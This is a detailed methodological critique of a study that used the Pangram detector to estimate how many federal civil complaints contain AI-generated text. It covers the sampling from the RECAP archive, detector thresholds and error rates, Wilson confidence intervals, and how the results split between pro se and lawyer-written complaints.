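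By a rough estimate, cases with lawyers contributed at least as much to the growth in docket activity as pro se cases did. Suppose a court had 100 cases before ChatGPT, 14 of them pro se, about the average share in the Integrated Database. At 16.9 entries each, the pro se cases generated about 240 entries, and a 158% rise in those entries adds about 370. The 86 represented cases went from 18.2 entries each to 22.5, which also adds about 370, even if the number of represented cases stayed the same.

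Docket entries are also a crude measure of work. The authors describe each one as "a claim on the court's time", but a lawyer's change of address and a 14-page ruling each count as one entry. Shah told Law360 Pulse that filings seemed "heavier", with more motions per case and maybe more pages. The paper's published results don't show either, because they combine all entry types and include no page counts.

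The federal courts have a better way to estimate judges' work. Krafka and Lombard (2005), in *2003-2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study*, combined how often each type of event happens in a case with how long judges need to deal with it. The courts use such weights to adjust their filing counts. In the U.S. Courts profile, weighted filings per judgeship rose 16%, from 503 in the year to June 2023 to 584 in the year to June 2026, but were still below the 605 recorded in 2021. These totals also include criminal cases and prisoner petitions, so they don't show how much of the increase came from people without lawyers.

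## How were the 1,600 complaints chosen?

Shah and Levy drew the complaints at random, but only from documents somebody had already added to the RECAP archive. People who sue without a lawyer rarely add theirs, so the sample is weakest on the group the study is mainly about.

### From a random day to a complaint

The researchers set a quota of 200 complaints for each calendar year from 2019 to 2026. Without a quota, a random draw would have produced very few complaints from 2026, which had barely begun. For each year, they repeated these steps until they had 200 documents:

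1. Pick a random day in the year.
2. Pick a random civil case from that day. Federal docket numbers for civil cases contain the letters "cv", so a search for those letters finds them.
3. Take the first document under docket entry 1, if the archive has it.
4. Keep the document if its description includes "complaint" or "petition", the case has a non-prisoner nature-of-suit code, and the PDF contains at least 500 characters of text.
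5. Remove the header that PACER adds automatically, with the court's name, the filing date and the case caption.
6. Send all the remaining text to Pangram's detector.

The study used docket entry 1 because in a federal civil case it is almost always the complaint. A random document from later in the docket could be a motion, a judge's memo or a routine scheduling order. The 500-character minimum, about 80 words, is meant to exclude files that are blank apart from the header, since CourtListener doesn't check the quality of the PDFs it receives.

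The filter for prisoner cases never removed a document, which is strange. Prisoner petitions made up about 18% of all civil filings in FY2025, so if the archive had the same mix of cases as the courts, the researchers would have drawn more than 300 prisoner cases while collecting 1,600 complaints. Perhaps people rarely upload the opening document in a prisoner's case. The archive would then lack nearly all the complaints from a group that is about 90% pro se, which would support Shah and Levy's view that it over-represents cases with lawyers. Or the filter may have missed prisoner cases, for example because the archive's records had no subject code for them, and some are in the sample. It would help to know how many cases Shah and Levy drew and discarded, and why, but they don't report this.

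### How documents reach the archive

Free Law Project collects the name, number, filing date and other basic details of every new district court case, according to its *Federal Cases and Filings*. It doesn't collect every complaint, because PACER charges for them. The researchers could therefore draw almost any case, but they could keep it only if someone had bought or received a copy of the complaint and shared it.

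Much of the sharing happens through a browser extension with around 30,000 users, which sends the archive a copy of any document they buy on PACER. Many users are journalists, and Free Law Project describes the documents that arrive this way as some of the most newsworthy in the country. The organisation also buys documents for paying clients, runs software that monitors popular cases, and hosts social media bots that download important filings. It downloads judges' opinions every night because they are free on PACER, but this doesn't add complaints to the archive.

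Filings can also reach the archive by email. Courts notify the people involved in a case of each new filing, and recipients can have a copy of each notification sent to the archive. LawNext's *Free Law Project Makes It Even Easier to Add PACER Documents* (2022) presented this as a tool for legal professionals.

All these routes depend on someone taking an interest in the case, often a lawyer, journalist or researcher. A pro se employment suit that gets no press attention can end without anyone sharing the complaint.

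The email route probably favours lawyers even more than the extension does. When a complaint is filed, the defendant's lawyer usually hasn't joined the case yet, so the plaintiff's lawyer may be the only person who gets the notification. The route also opened in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. If it brought in more complaints by lawyers, the mix of documents in the archive changed at about the time ChatGPT became available. Shah and Levy don't discuss this possibility.

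### Whose complaints were they?

The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,600 complaints came from lawyers and how many from people representing themselves (pro se). Law360 Pulse nevertheless presented the results as evidence about pro se filings.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that pro se plaintiffs filed 22.3% of non-prisoner civil cases in July to September 2025. If the 200 complaints from 2026 had matched that share, about 45 would have been pro se, enough to account for all 36 that the detector flagged. But if pro se complaints were half as common in the archive as in the courts, there would have been only about 22. At least 14 of the flagged complaints would then have come from lawyers, even if the detector had flagged every pro se complaint.

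Shah and Levy could probably have found the actual split between lawyers and pro se plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 pro se complaints from CourtListener and matched 97% of them to the Integrated Database. If Shah and Levy had matched their 1,600 complaints the same way, they could have used the database's PROSE field to report a separate rate for each group and weight the two rates to reflect the courts' real mix.

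A separate test of pro se complaints also looks more feasible than the authors thought. Cohen-Sasson's collection covers only two broad case categories over eight fiscal years but still averages about 1,600 complaints a year. That suggests the archive had enough complaints for a pro se sample of 200 a year, at least up to 2025.

### What the sampling rules favour and what they leave out

The rules for selecting cases could also have shifted the result. Shah and Levy don't discuss the effects below, which are inferences from the procedure they describe.

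Choosing the day first gives extra weight to cases from quiet days. Suppose the courts receive *N* cases over *D* days, including *n* on one particular day. On each draw, a case from that day has a chance of 1/(*D* × *n*), compared with 1/*N* if the researchers had drawn from the whole year's cases at once. The ratio of the two chances is

(*N*/*D*) / *n*,

which is the average number of cases per day divided by the number on that day. If the average is 800 and a Saturday brings only 40, each Saturday case has 20 times the chance it would have in a simple random draw.

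This affects the result only if AI use is different on quiet days. If 2% of complaints arrived at weekends, and AI text appeared in 30% of those but 15% of the rest, the true share would be 15.3%, but a sample that drew equally from all seven days would give 19.3%. There is no evidence that weekend filers use more AI, and the researchers may have sampled only working days, so the effect could be zero.

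The day-first method also prevents a thousand near-identical injury suits, filed by one law firm on a single day, from dominating the sample. This matters because none of the filters removes mass litigation, though the authors excluded it from their filing counts. Law firms can produce such complaints from a template without AI, so any that got into the sample probably lowered the flagged share.

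The filter probably excludes most cases that defendants move from state court to federal court. Such a case usually opens with a notice of removal, which the defendant's side writes, with the plaintiff's original complaint attached. A description that reads "notice of removal" contains neither "complaint" nor "petition", so the case fails the filter. If the description also mentions the attached complaint, the case may pass, but the detector then gets the notice instead of the complaint.

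Some pro se cases may drop out for a similar reason. Cohen-Sasson found that 35.9% of pro se cases filed after ChatGPT's release had a fee waiver. If a court logs the waiver request before the complaint, entry 1 is the request instead of the complaint. The sample also misses people who turn to a chatbot only after a judge rejects their first complaint, because an amended complaint gets a later entry number.

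Handwritten complaints are likely to fail the text filter. A scan is a picture of a page, so the file has no characters to count unless someone has run text-recognition software on it. The handwritten complaint that began Donald Sauve's lawsuit might not have qualified. Some handwritten complaints could still pass if the plaintiff used a court's printed form, since the form's own wording can easily exceed 500 characters.

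Excluding handwritten complaints would make AI text look more common than it is, because few of their writers are likely to have used a chatbot. For example, if the filter had removed 20 handwritten complaints from the 2026 group and none of them contained AI text, including them would lower the share with AI text from 18% (36 of 200) to 16.4% (36 of 220).

Another problem with the 2026 group is that it covers only the start of the year. Shah and Levy's SSRN listing is dated 20 March, so the complaints probably come from about eleven weeks, or slightly more if they added some while editing the draft. The 2025 group covers a full year, with a midpoint in early July, only about seven months before the midpoint of the 2026 group. The increase between the two groups therefore happened faster than it appears on a chart of yearly figures. Because the 2026 group covers only the start of the year,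 18% is not an estimate for 2026 as a whole.

Averaging all 800 complaints from 2023 onwards also gives too much weight to early 2026, when AI text was most common. Those months supplied a quarter of the complaints but make up less than a tenth of the period.

The newest complaints also had much less time to reach the archive. People had seven years to buy a complaint from 2019 but only weeks to buy one from February 2026. Early buyers may be mostly reporters and lawyers who monitor new filings, in which case the 2026 group would contain more prominent cases than the older groups.

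### Is 18% a lower bound?

Shah and Levy argue that if pro se litigants use AI more than attorneys do, the shortage of pro se complaints makes their results a lower bound on the true share of complaints with AI text.

The argument is easy to check with algebra. Let *p* be the share of pro se complaints that contain AI text and *a* the share of lawyers' complaints that do. Let *S* be the pro se share of complaints in the courts and *s* the pro se share of the sample. Then

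true share − sample share = (*S* − *s*) × (*p* − *a*).

Having too few pro se complaints in the sample would make the 18% figure too low if pro se litigants used AI more than lawyers did, and too high if they used it less.

Evidence from state courts supports the authors' assumption. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in 72% of complaints that self-represented (pro se) litigants filed in California's Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with about a third of those that attorneys filed, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The county is in Silicon Valley, and the researchers measured AI text differently. Their rates clearly don't transfer to the federal sample, because at those rates about a third of it would have been flagged even if it had no pro se complaints. But the gap is so large that pro se litigants probably use AI more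 than attorneys in federal court too.

The formula also shows how far above 18% the true share could be. These estimates set *S* at 22%, based on Cohen-Sasson's figure for the summer of 2025. If 10% of the sample was pro se and half of all pro se complaints contained AI text, then about 14% of lawyers' complaints must have contained it for the sample to reach 18%, and the true share would be about 22%. The true share would be highest if the sample had no pro se complaints and every pro se complaint in the courts contained AI text. It would then be 36%, twice the reported figure.

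These calculations assume that the pro se complaints in the sample are typical of pro se complaints in general. But the archive could attract AI-drafted complaints if, for example, chatbots encouraged users to upload complaints to CourtListener or install the RECAP extension. That would make pro se documents too common in the later years. Shah and Levy informally tested several widely used AI tools and couldn't get them to do this.

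But people could find the extension without a chatbot's advice. A pro se plaintiff might install it to avoid PACER fees, and someone comfortable with such software may also be more likely to use AI. Journalists and researchers who write about AI in the courts buy the filings they want to discuss, and those who use the extension add them to the archive. These uploads, along with the possible loss of handwritten complaints, could make AI text more common in the sampled pro se complaints than in pro se complaints generally. The mix of people who upload documents is still more likely to make the 18% too low than too high, but the design doesn't guarantee that it is a lower bound.

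## How does the detector decide that a complaint contains AI text?

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a detector that scores how AI-written a text looks, and counted a complaint as containing AI text if its score was above zero. Their test on older complaints shows that this rule rarely flags legal writing by humans. They didn't test how much AI text it misses.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Pangram is a neural network similar to the language models behind chatbots, but it outputs a score instead of text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, by company researchers Emi and Spero (2024), describes how they trained an early version. They started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For each document they used in training, they had a language model write a counterpart, called a synthetic mirror, on the same topic and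 of about the same length. The mirror of an 80-word, three-star restaurant review would be another 80-word, three-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the network might learn to distinguish AI texts by their length or topic instead of by how they are written.

Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping, because most were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained network over the remaining human documents, made mirrors of the ones it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again with those added. They repeated this until the results stopped improving. The technique, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate on human text they had set aside from 2.29% to 0.02%.

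The training documents included 15 million reviews, 7 million books and 3 million scientific papers, but had no category for legal documents. Emi and Spero also left email out of the training data, so their email results give some idea of how well the detector works on an unfamiliar kind of writing. At first the network flagged 6.6% of human-written emails as AI. After hard negative mining on the other categories, the rate was between zero and 0.8%, depending on which of their report's figures you use.

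That version sorted texts into human and AI, which doesn't suit a draft that a person writes and a chatbot improves. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Pangram 3 to address this problem. They had language models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, measured how much each text had changed, and trained a network to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, measures how much AI contributed to a text, not the probability that AI wrote it.

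### Reading a long complaint

A complaint can run to dozens of pages, but Pangram 3.1 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, or very roughly 750 words. The version's model card, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, describes what the software does with longer documents:

1. It divides the text into overlapping windows and scores each one.
2. Where a score is uncertain, or neighbouring windows disagree, it scores smaller windows to find where AI text starts and stops.
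3. It combines the scores for each sentence, and groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores into passages.
4. It labels each passage as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

The software can detect AI-written passages of about 75 words or more, so it could find one long AI-written paragraph in a human complaint but not a lone AI-written sentence. The developers adjusted the scores so that a false positive is one-fifth as likely as a false negative.

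The software reports what fractions of the whole document are human, AI-assisted and AI-generated (Spero, 2026, *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide*). If a chatbot wrote 300 words of a 6,000-word complaint and the software flagged exactly those words, the AI-generated fraction would be 5%.

Pangram 3.1 accepts at most 75,000 characters, or around 12,000 words. Shah and Levy don't say how they handled any complaint over a limit like this.

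### What a threshold does

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold. The benchmark study that Shah and Levy rely on, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, defines the two error rates in terms of this choice. Let *s* be a text's score and *τ* the threshold, and let *y* be 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. Then

false positive rate = Pr[*s* ≥ *τ* | *y* = 0]

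false negative rate = Pr[*s* < *τ* | *y* = 1].

The false positive rate is the chance that a human text scores high enough to count as AI, and the false negative rate is the chance that an AI text scores too low. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The table shows this tradeoff in the tests of Pangram. The range in the last column covers four language models.

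| Threshold | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.6% to 3.8% |

### The "strictly positive" rule

Shah and Levy flagged a complaint if Pangram gave it a "strictly positive probability" of being AI-generated. That is the lowest possible threshold, and they probably didn't apply it to the raw score. Jabarian and Imas lowered Pangram's threshold until it flagged 10% of their human passages, so at least 10% must have scored above zero. At that rate, the rule would have flagged about 80 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but it flagged only one. The comparison is loose, because many of those passages were short and Pangram's scores are less noisy on long texts. Low scores can also be normal for human writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint,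 but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats anything below 0.16 as human when using a detector based on EditLens.

The authors more likely used the AI-generated fraction, which Spero's guide gives as the replacement for the old probability field. This fraction should be exactly zero unless Pangram labels at least one passage as AI-generated, so "strictly positive" would mean that Pangram found at least one such passage.

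Under this rule, a complaint with one AI paragraph counts the same as one written entirely by a chatbot. The 18% for early 2026 is therefore the share of complaints in which Pangram found some AI text, which could be much higher than the share that AI mostly wrote. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which also used Pangram, classed a book as having "light" AI text if the detector flagged up to 25% of its windows, and "substantial" AI text above that. Shah and Levy could have made a similar distinction if they used version 3, which returns the fractions with every result.

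The rule may also miss a common use of AI. If a plaintiff wrote a complaint and asked ChatGPT to improve the wording, Pangram 3 might label it AI-assisted, and the AI-generated fraction would stay at zero. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change the user's own text. Counting AI-assisted passages could therefore make a large difference, but Shah and Levy don't say whether they did.

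Long complaints also have more chances to trigger a false flag. If each of *n* windows has an independent chance *f* of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. For 15 windows and an *f* of 0.1%, this is about 1.5%. Pangram's software reduces false flags by removing isolated outliers, and the results for the older complaints suggest that the problem wasn't serious.

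### Which version of Pangram?

The paper doesn't give the version or settings of its detector, Pangram. Version 3.0 became available to outside programs on 5 January 2026, and version 3.1 came out on 16 January. Version 3.2, which catches more AI text, came out on 27 February, according to *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026). Version 2 remained available until 1 April. The authors could have used any of these for a draft dated March, and might have used more than one, because the company automatically moved users of 3.0 to 3.1.

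The settings could matter even more than the version. Version 2's basic service judged a document by its first window alone. A complaint's opening pages mostly identify the parties and explain why the court has jurisdiction, so the service would have missed a chatbot's account of the facts on page five. Pangram's documentation also describes a short prediction that cuts the text off after 512 tokens. Shah and Levy may well have avoided both, since they stress that they submitted the complete complaint, but the software doesn't necessarily analyze everything it receives.

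It's probably too late to repeat the test exactly, because version 2 was due to close in April and The Decoder reported that Pangram 3 would be available only until 30 September 2026. Someone could still run the same 1,600 complaints through the current version, which would show how much the result depends on the detector.

### The benchmark

Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram with commercial competitors GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and with an open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model. They used 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. None were legal documents. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart.

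Pangram did best. With the threshold tuned for each detector and type of text, it wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any category. It wrongly flagged none of the novels or résumés. The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages. Tuning thresholds on the same passages used for the test makes every detector look more accurate than it is, but Pangram also did well at the fixed thresholds in the table above.

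Shah and Levy repeat the finding that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy, which makes GPTZero sound worse than it was. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages at every fixed threshold because its scores barely varied. It could get below 0.5% only with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. OriginalityAI could meet the limit, but it then missed between 0.8% and 23% of AI passages, depending on which language model wrote them.

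Jabarian and Imas also tried two harder tests. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human text and missed 22% of the news items by Claude Opus 4, though there were only about nine. These errors hardly matter for complaints, which are much longer. In the other test, they rewrote the AI passages with StealthGPT, a tool designed to make AI text look human. Pangram still caught all the novels and résumés and missed no more than 5% in any other category, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

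The hit rule depends on how often Pangram would find a single AI-written paragraph in a human-written complaint. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because each of its passages was written entirely by a human, entirely by an AI, or by one AI and then rewritten by another.

Shah and Levy thank Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, for access to it, and Jabarian for helpful discussion. Jabarian also co-wrote, with Imas, the only research on the detector's accuracy that Shah and Levy cite. These connections make independent tests more valuable, though they aren't evidence of bias, and Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest.

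### One flag in 800

The paper's best evidence of the detector's accuracy is its test on the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The detector flagged only one, and that flag is almost certainly a mistake because hardly any of these complaints could contain ChatGPT's writing. The flag might be correct if the complaint dates from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release.

The test makes up for the lack of legal text in the benchmark, at least for false positives, because it used real complaints and presumably the same software and settings as for the later years. According to Pangram 3.1's model card, false positives are more likely in templated writing, tables of contents and reference sections, and errors in reading PDFs can cause problems. Complaints often contain such text, and Shah and Levy worked from PDFs. If these factors often caused false positives, the detector should have flagged more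 of the old complaints.

The evidence is weaker for people without lawyers, who probably wrote few of the 800. If they wrote 60 and the detector flagged none, the actual false positive rate for their writing could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, by a standard rule of thumb. But even if people without lawyers had written all 200 complaints from 2026, a 5% false positive rate would produce only about 10 flags, far fewer than the 36 the study found.

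The old complaints can't show how often Pangram misses AI text, because a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly on them. To measure misses, Shah and Levy needed complaints they knew a chatbot had written. They could have made some by giving chatbots the facts of the old cases and asking for new complaints, much as Emi and Spero made their mirrors.

### Tests from 2026

More recent tests also found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and Pangram flagged two of them. Epoch AI, a research group, tested version 3.3.2 on 495 human passages from before 2022 and got no false positives.

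The miss rate depends much more on the text. When Epoch AI gave three leading models a simple prompt, Pangram caught all 297 passages they wrote. When the models had to imitate an author's style from five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 missed 3.3% of fully AI-written documents. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on plain text by leading models, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human texts. Pangram caught 87% of the narrative prose but only 66% of the mathematical proofs.

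Formal, technical writing seems to be harder for Pangram to classify, and complaints are more formal and technical than blog posts. Pangram may therefore miss considerably more AI text in complaints than the 0.5% to 3.8% that Shah and Levy quote. None of these tests used legal documents, and all of them used versions of Pangram released after the study.

The detector can miss more AI text when new language models come out, until Pangram updates it. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that its detector had recently been mistaking some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. The problem probably arose too late to affect the study's complaints. According to Pangram's model card for version 3.3, the previous version also sometimes labelled the later parts of long AI documents as human. That flaw would have had little effect on the study, because Shah and Levy counted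 a complaint as containing AI text if even one passage was labelled as AI.

### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law's critique calls AI-detection software "a suspect research method". Some of its objections are fair, but much of its evidence is about older detectors.

One objection to Pangram is that it is a "proprietary black-box algorithm". Outsiders can't inspect the commercial version, but they can measure its errors by testing it on texts whose origin they know, and they can compare it with another detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group and 10 of the second differently. This doesn't show which detector was right, but they disagreed on more than a fifth of the articles Pangram had labelled AI, which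 suggests that Shah and Levy should have tried a second detector on the complaints they flagged.

The critique also warns that detectors are more likely to flag writing by people who aren't native English speakers. The 2023 research it cites found this to be a serious problem when it tested several detectors on 91 essays from an English exam. In the company's own tests, Pangram flagged none of those essays (Emi and Spero), none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian university students. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), an independent study of graduate school applications, found no sign of more false positives among international applicants, although it mainly used GPTZero. Pangram may not have fully solved the problem by early 2026, since the company listed fewer false positives on non-native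 English among the improvements in version 3.3. Pangram could also label a complaint AI-assisted if the litigant translated it with software, because it counts translation as light assistance.

The critique cites a fall in detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6% after paraphrasing. That result comes from a 2023 experiment with DetectGPT, an academic method that did so badly in Emi and Spero's comparison that they left it out of their detailed results. Pangram's small losses against StealthGPT are more relevant. According to Shah and Levy, most district courts now require attorneys to certify whether they used AI, so some lawyers may have a reason to disguise AI text. But successful disguises would make the study's figures too low, so they can't explain why the flagged share rose.

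The objection about documents that mix human and AI writing is the most relevant to complaints. Thai and colleagues tested an older version of Pangram on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, using a threshold of 0.001, close to Shah and Levy's rule. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 94% for EditLens. Their accuracy figures imply that nearly all of the older version's errors were failures to flag AI involvement, and that it missed more than a quarter of the texts AI had written or edited. If Shah and Levy used version 2, they could have missed many complaints that people drafted and then improved with a chatbot.

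## How do 36 flagged complaints become "one in five"?

The detector flagged 36 of the 200 complaints from early 2026, which is 18%. Shah and Levy rounded this up to "roughly one in five", though one in six (16.7%) would have been slightly closer.

The paper gives the share of complaints flagged in each year from 2023, and multiplying each share by 200 gives the number of flagged complaints. The last column of the table shows how far each share could be off because of random sampling.

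| Filed in | Complaints tested | Flagged | Flagged share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |
| 2023 to 2026 | 800 | 66 | 8.2% | 6.5% to 10.4% |

"One in five" therefore describes only the newest group. Over the whole period from 2023, the detector flagged 8.2% of complaints, or about one in twelve. The share rose so quickly that this average is far too high for 2023 and far too low for 2026.

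### How much could be luck?

Suppose the detector would flag 18% of all the early-2026 complaints the researchers could have sampled. A sample of 200 would then contain 36 flagged complaints on average, but a particular sample could easily have 30 or 42. The researchers had only one sample, so they had to infer which overall shares could plausibly have produced its 36 flags.

Shah and Levy did this with a method called the Wilson interval. Their chart shows the intervals as error bars without listing the values, but anyone can calculate them from the counts. Let *f* be the flagged share of the sample, *n* the number of complaints in it, and *t* the share the detector would flag if it could read every complaint the researchers might have drawn. The interval contains every *t* that satisfies

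|*f* − *t*| ≤ *z* × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much the flagged share typically varies between samples of this size. So the method keeps a value of *t* if the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of it, and discards it otherwise. Solving for *t* gives the two ends of the interval:

[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

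For early 2026, *f* is 0.18 and *n* is 200. The middle of the interval is 0.1896/1.0192, or 18.6%, and the distance to each end is 0.0541/1.0192, or 5.3 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 13.3% to 23.9%, or about one complaint in eight to one in four. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value of *t*.

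A simpler method, which many textbooks teach first, uses *f* instead of *t* in the standard error. For early 2026 it gives a similar range, 12.7% to 23.3%. For the 800 older complaints, only one of which was flagged, it gives −0.1% to 0.4%, but a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval for those complaints, 0.02% to 0.7%, stays above zero, and its higher upper limit allows for the possibility that luck kept the number of flags down to one.

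Both "one in five" and "one in six" are well inside the interval for early 2026, so we can't tell from the data which is more accurate. Even a sample of 800 complaints from those months probably wouldn't have been large enough to tell. If the detector had flagged 18% of them, the interval would have been 15.5% to 20.8%, which includes both.

The flagged share probably rose from 2025 to early 2026, but the yearly rates make the rise look more certain than it is. The two intervals overlap, and a 95% interval for the difference between the years runs from 0.6 to 14.4 percentage points, which fits anything from a tiny increase to more than a doubling. The evidence for a rise between 2024 and 2025, from 7 flags to 21, is stronger.

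The two flags from 2023 are weak evidence of any AI text that year. With the one flag from earlier years, there were three in 1,000 complaints. If all three were errors scattered at random, there would be about a 10% chance that two or more fell among the 200 complaints from 2023. Errors alone are not a plausible explanation for the 36 flags from 2026, because the detector would have had to make them 144 times as often as it did on complaints from before 2023.

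All these intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the archive's shortage of pro se complaints or the AI-generated text that the detector misses.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Simple algebra can correct a flagged share for the two error rates if they are known. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Flags come from two sources. Some are on complaints that do contain AI text, minus the ones the detector misses, and some are on human-written complaints that it flags by mistake. So

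flagged share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

The 800 older complaints suggest a false positive rate of 1/800, or 0.125%. For the false negative rate, Shah and Levy quote the benchmark's range of 0.5% to 3.8%. With the higher of these, the true share for early 2026 is

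(0.18 − 0.00125) / (1 − 0.00125 − 0.038) = 0.186,

or 18.6%. In a sample of 200, that means about 37 complaints with AI text, of which the detector found all but one or two. With the lower rate of 0.5%, the correction changes almost nothing and the answer is still 18.0%.

The miss rate for complaints could be much higher than the benchmark's. If the detector missed half of all complaints with AI text, the true share would be 0.17875/0.49875, or about 36%. About 72 of the 200 complaints would have contained AI text, and the detector would have found 36 of them. The table applies both corrections to every year.

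| Filed in | Flagged share | True share if 3.8% missed | True share if 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 2025 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% | 18.6% | 35.8% |

Uncertainty about the miss rate therefore matters more than sampling error. Sampling error could put the 18% off by five or six percentage points in either direction, while raising the assumed miss rate from 3.8% to 50% adds 17 points. Testing thousands more complaints would narrow the interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about the miss rate.

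False positives matter mainly in the early years. If the false positive rate were 0.7%, the top of its interval, the corrected share for early 2026 would fall only from 18.6% to 18.1%. For 2023 it would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, so false positives could account for most of that year's total.

The correction preserves the upward trend as long as the miss rate was similar in every year, because dividing all the shares by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. The trend would be false if complaints in 2023 and 2025 contained AI text as often as those in early 2026 and the detector missed more of them. If it missed 3.8% of such complaints in 2026, it would have to have missed about 44% in 2025 and about 95% in 2023. This seems unlikely, since detectors usually have more trouble with new language models, and the newest models were available only to people filing in the later years.

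### What counts as a flagged complaint

One AI-written passage was probably enough for a flag, so the 18% is a share of complaints, not of their text. If all complaints were the same length, AI would have written 1.8% of all the words by writing a tenth of each flagged complaint, or 18% by writing every flagged complaint in full. Shah and Levy published nothing that would show the actual share.

The 18% also doesn't measure how many people used AI for their lawsuits. Someone could ask a chatbot which law applies and then write the complaint themselves, leaving no AI-generated text to detect. The researchers didn't test later filings, such as motions, so they would have missed a plaintiff who wrote her own complaint but used ChatGPT for everything after it.

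The detector classifies a text by how it is written and doesn't look up the cases it cites, so the 18% is not the share of complaints with invented court decisions, the best-known hazard of using chatbots for legal work. A flagged complaint may cite only real cases or none at all, and a person writing their own complaint may include a fake case copied from a chatbot. Shah and Levy plan to study the rate of invented citations later.

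Counts of known incidents can't fill this gap. 404 Media had used a database of court cases for an article about lawyers caught using AI, and reported that 804 of the database's 1,353 entries were pro se cases. The database includes only cases where somebody noticed the problem, and nobody has counted all the filings in which AI was used without incident.

AI text isn't necessarily a defect, either. Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, interviewed Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, who recognises AI filings by their prose and sometimes by their invented cases. Braswell has to check them carefully for errors, but gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants wrote themselves, because the arguments are easier to follow. A clear filing and one with an invented case would count the same in the 18%.

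### The missing split

Because lawyers wrote some of the complaints, nobody can work out the pro se rate from the overall rate alone. As before, let *s* be the pro se share of the sample. If the detector flagged a share *p* of the pro se complaints and a share *a* of the lawyers' complaints, then

0.18 = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *a*.

This is one equation with three unknowns, so many combinations fit it. Each row of the table below is a made-up sample of 200 complaints, 36 of them flagged.

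| Pro se complaints | Of these, flagged | Lawyers' complaints | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 (90%) | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| 40 | 20 (50%) | 160 | 16 (10%) |
| 60 | 22 (37%) | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| 40 | 4 (10%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |

In the first three rows, the detector flags 10% of lawyers' complaints, but the pro se rate ranges from 37% to 90% depending only on how many pro se complaints are in the sample. In the last row, lawyers use AI twice as often as people without lawyers. The findings from Santa Clara County make that unlikely, but the total of 36 flags doesn't rule it out.

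If the study had published the split, readers could have calculated the pro se rate from the counts, but not precisely. For example, if the sample had 40 pro se complaints and the detector flagged 20, the 95% interval would be 35% to 65%. A useful estimate would need a larger sample made up only of pro se complaints. Cohen-Sasson used such a sample to estimate that 13.9% of the complaints not written on court forms contained AI text, but that estimate used a different detection method and covered the whole period since generative AI arrived.

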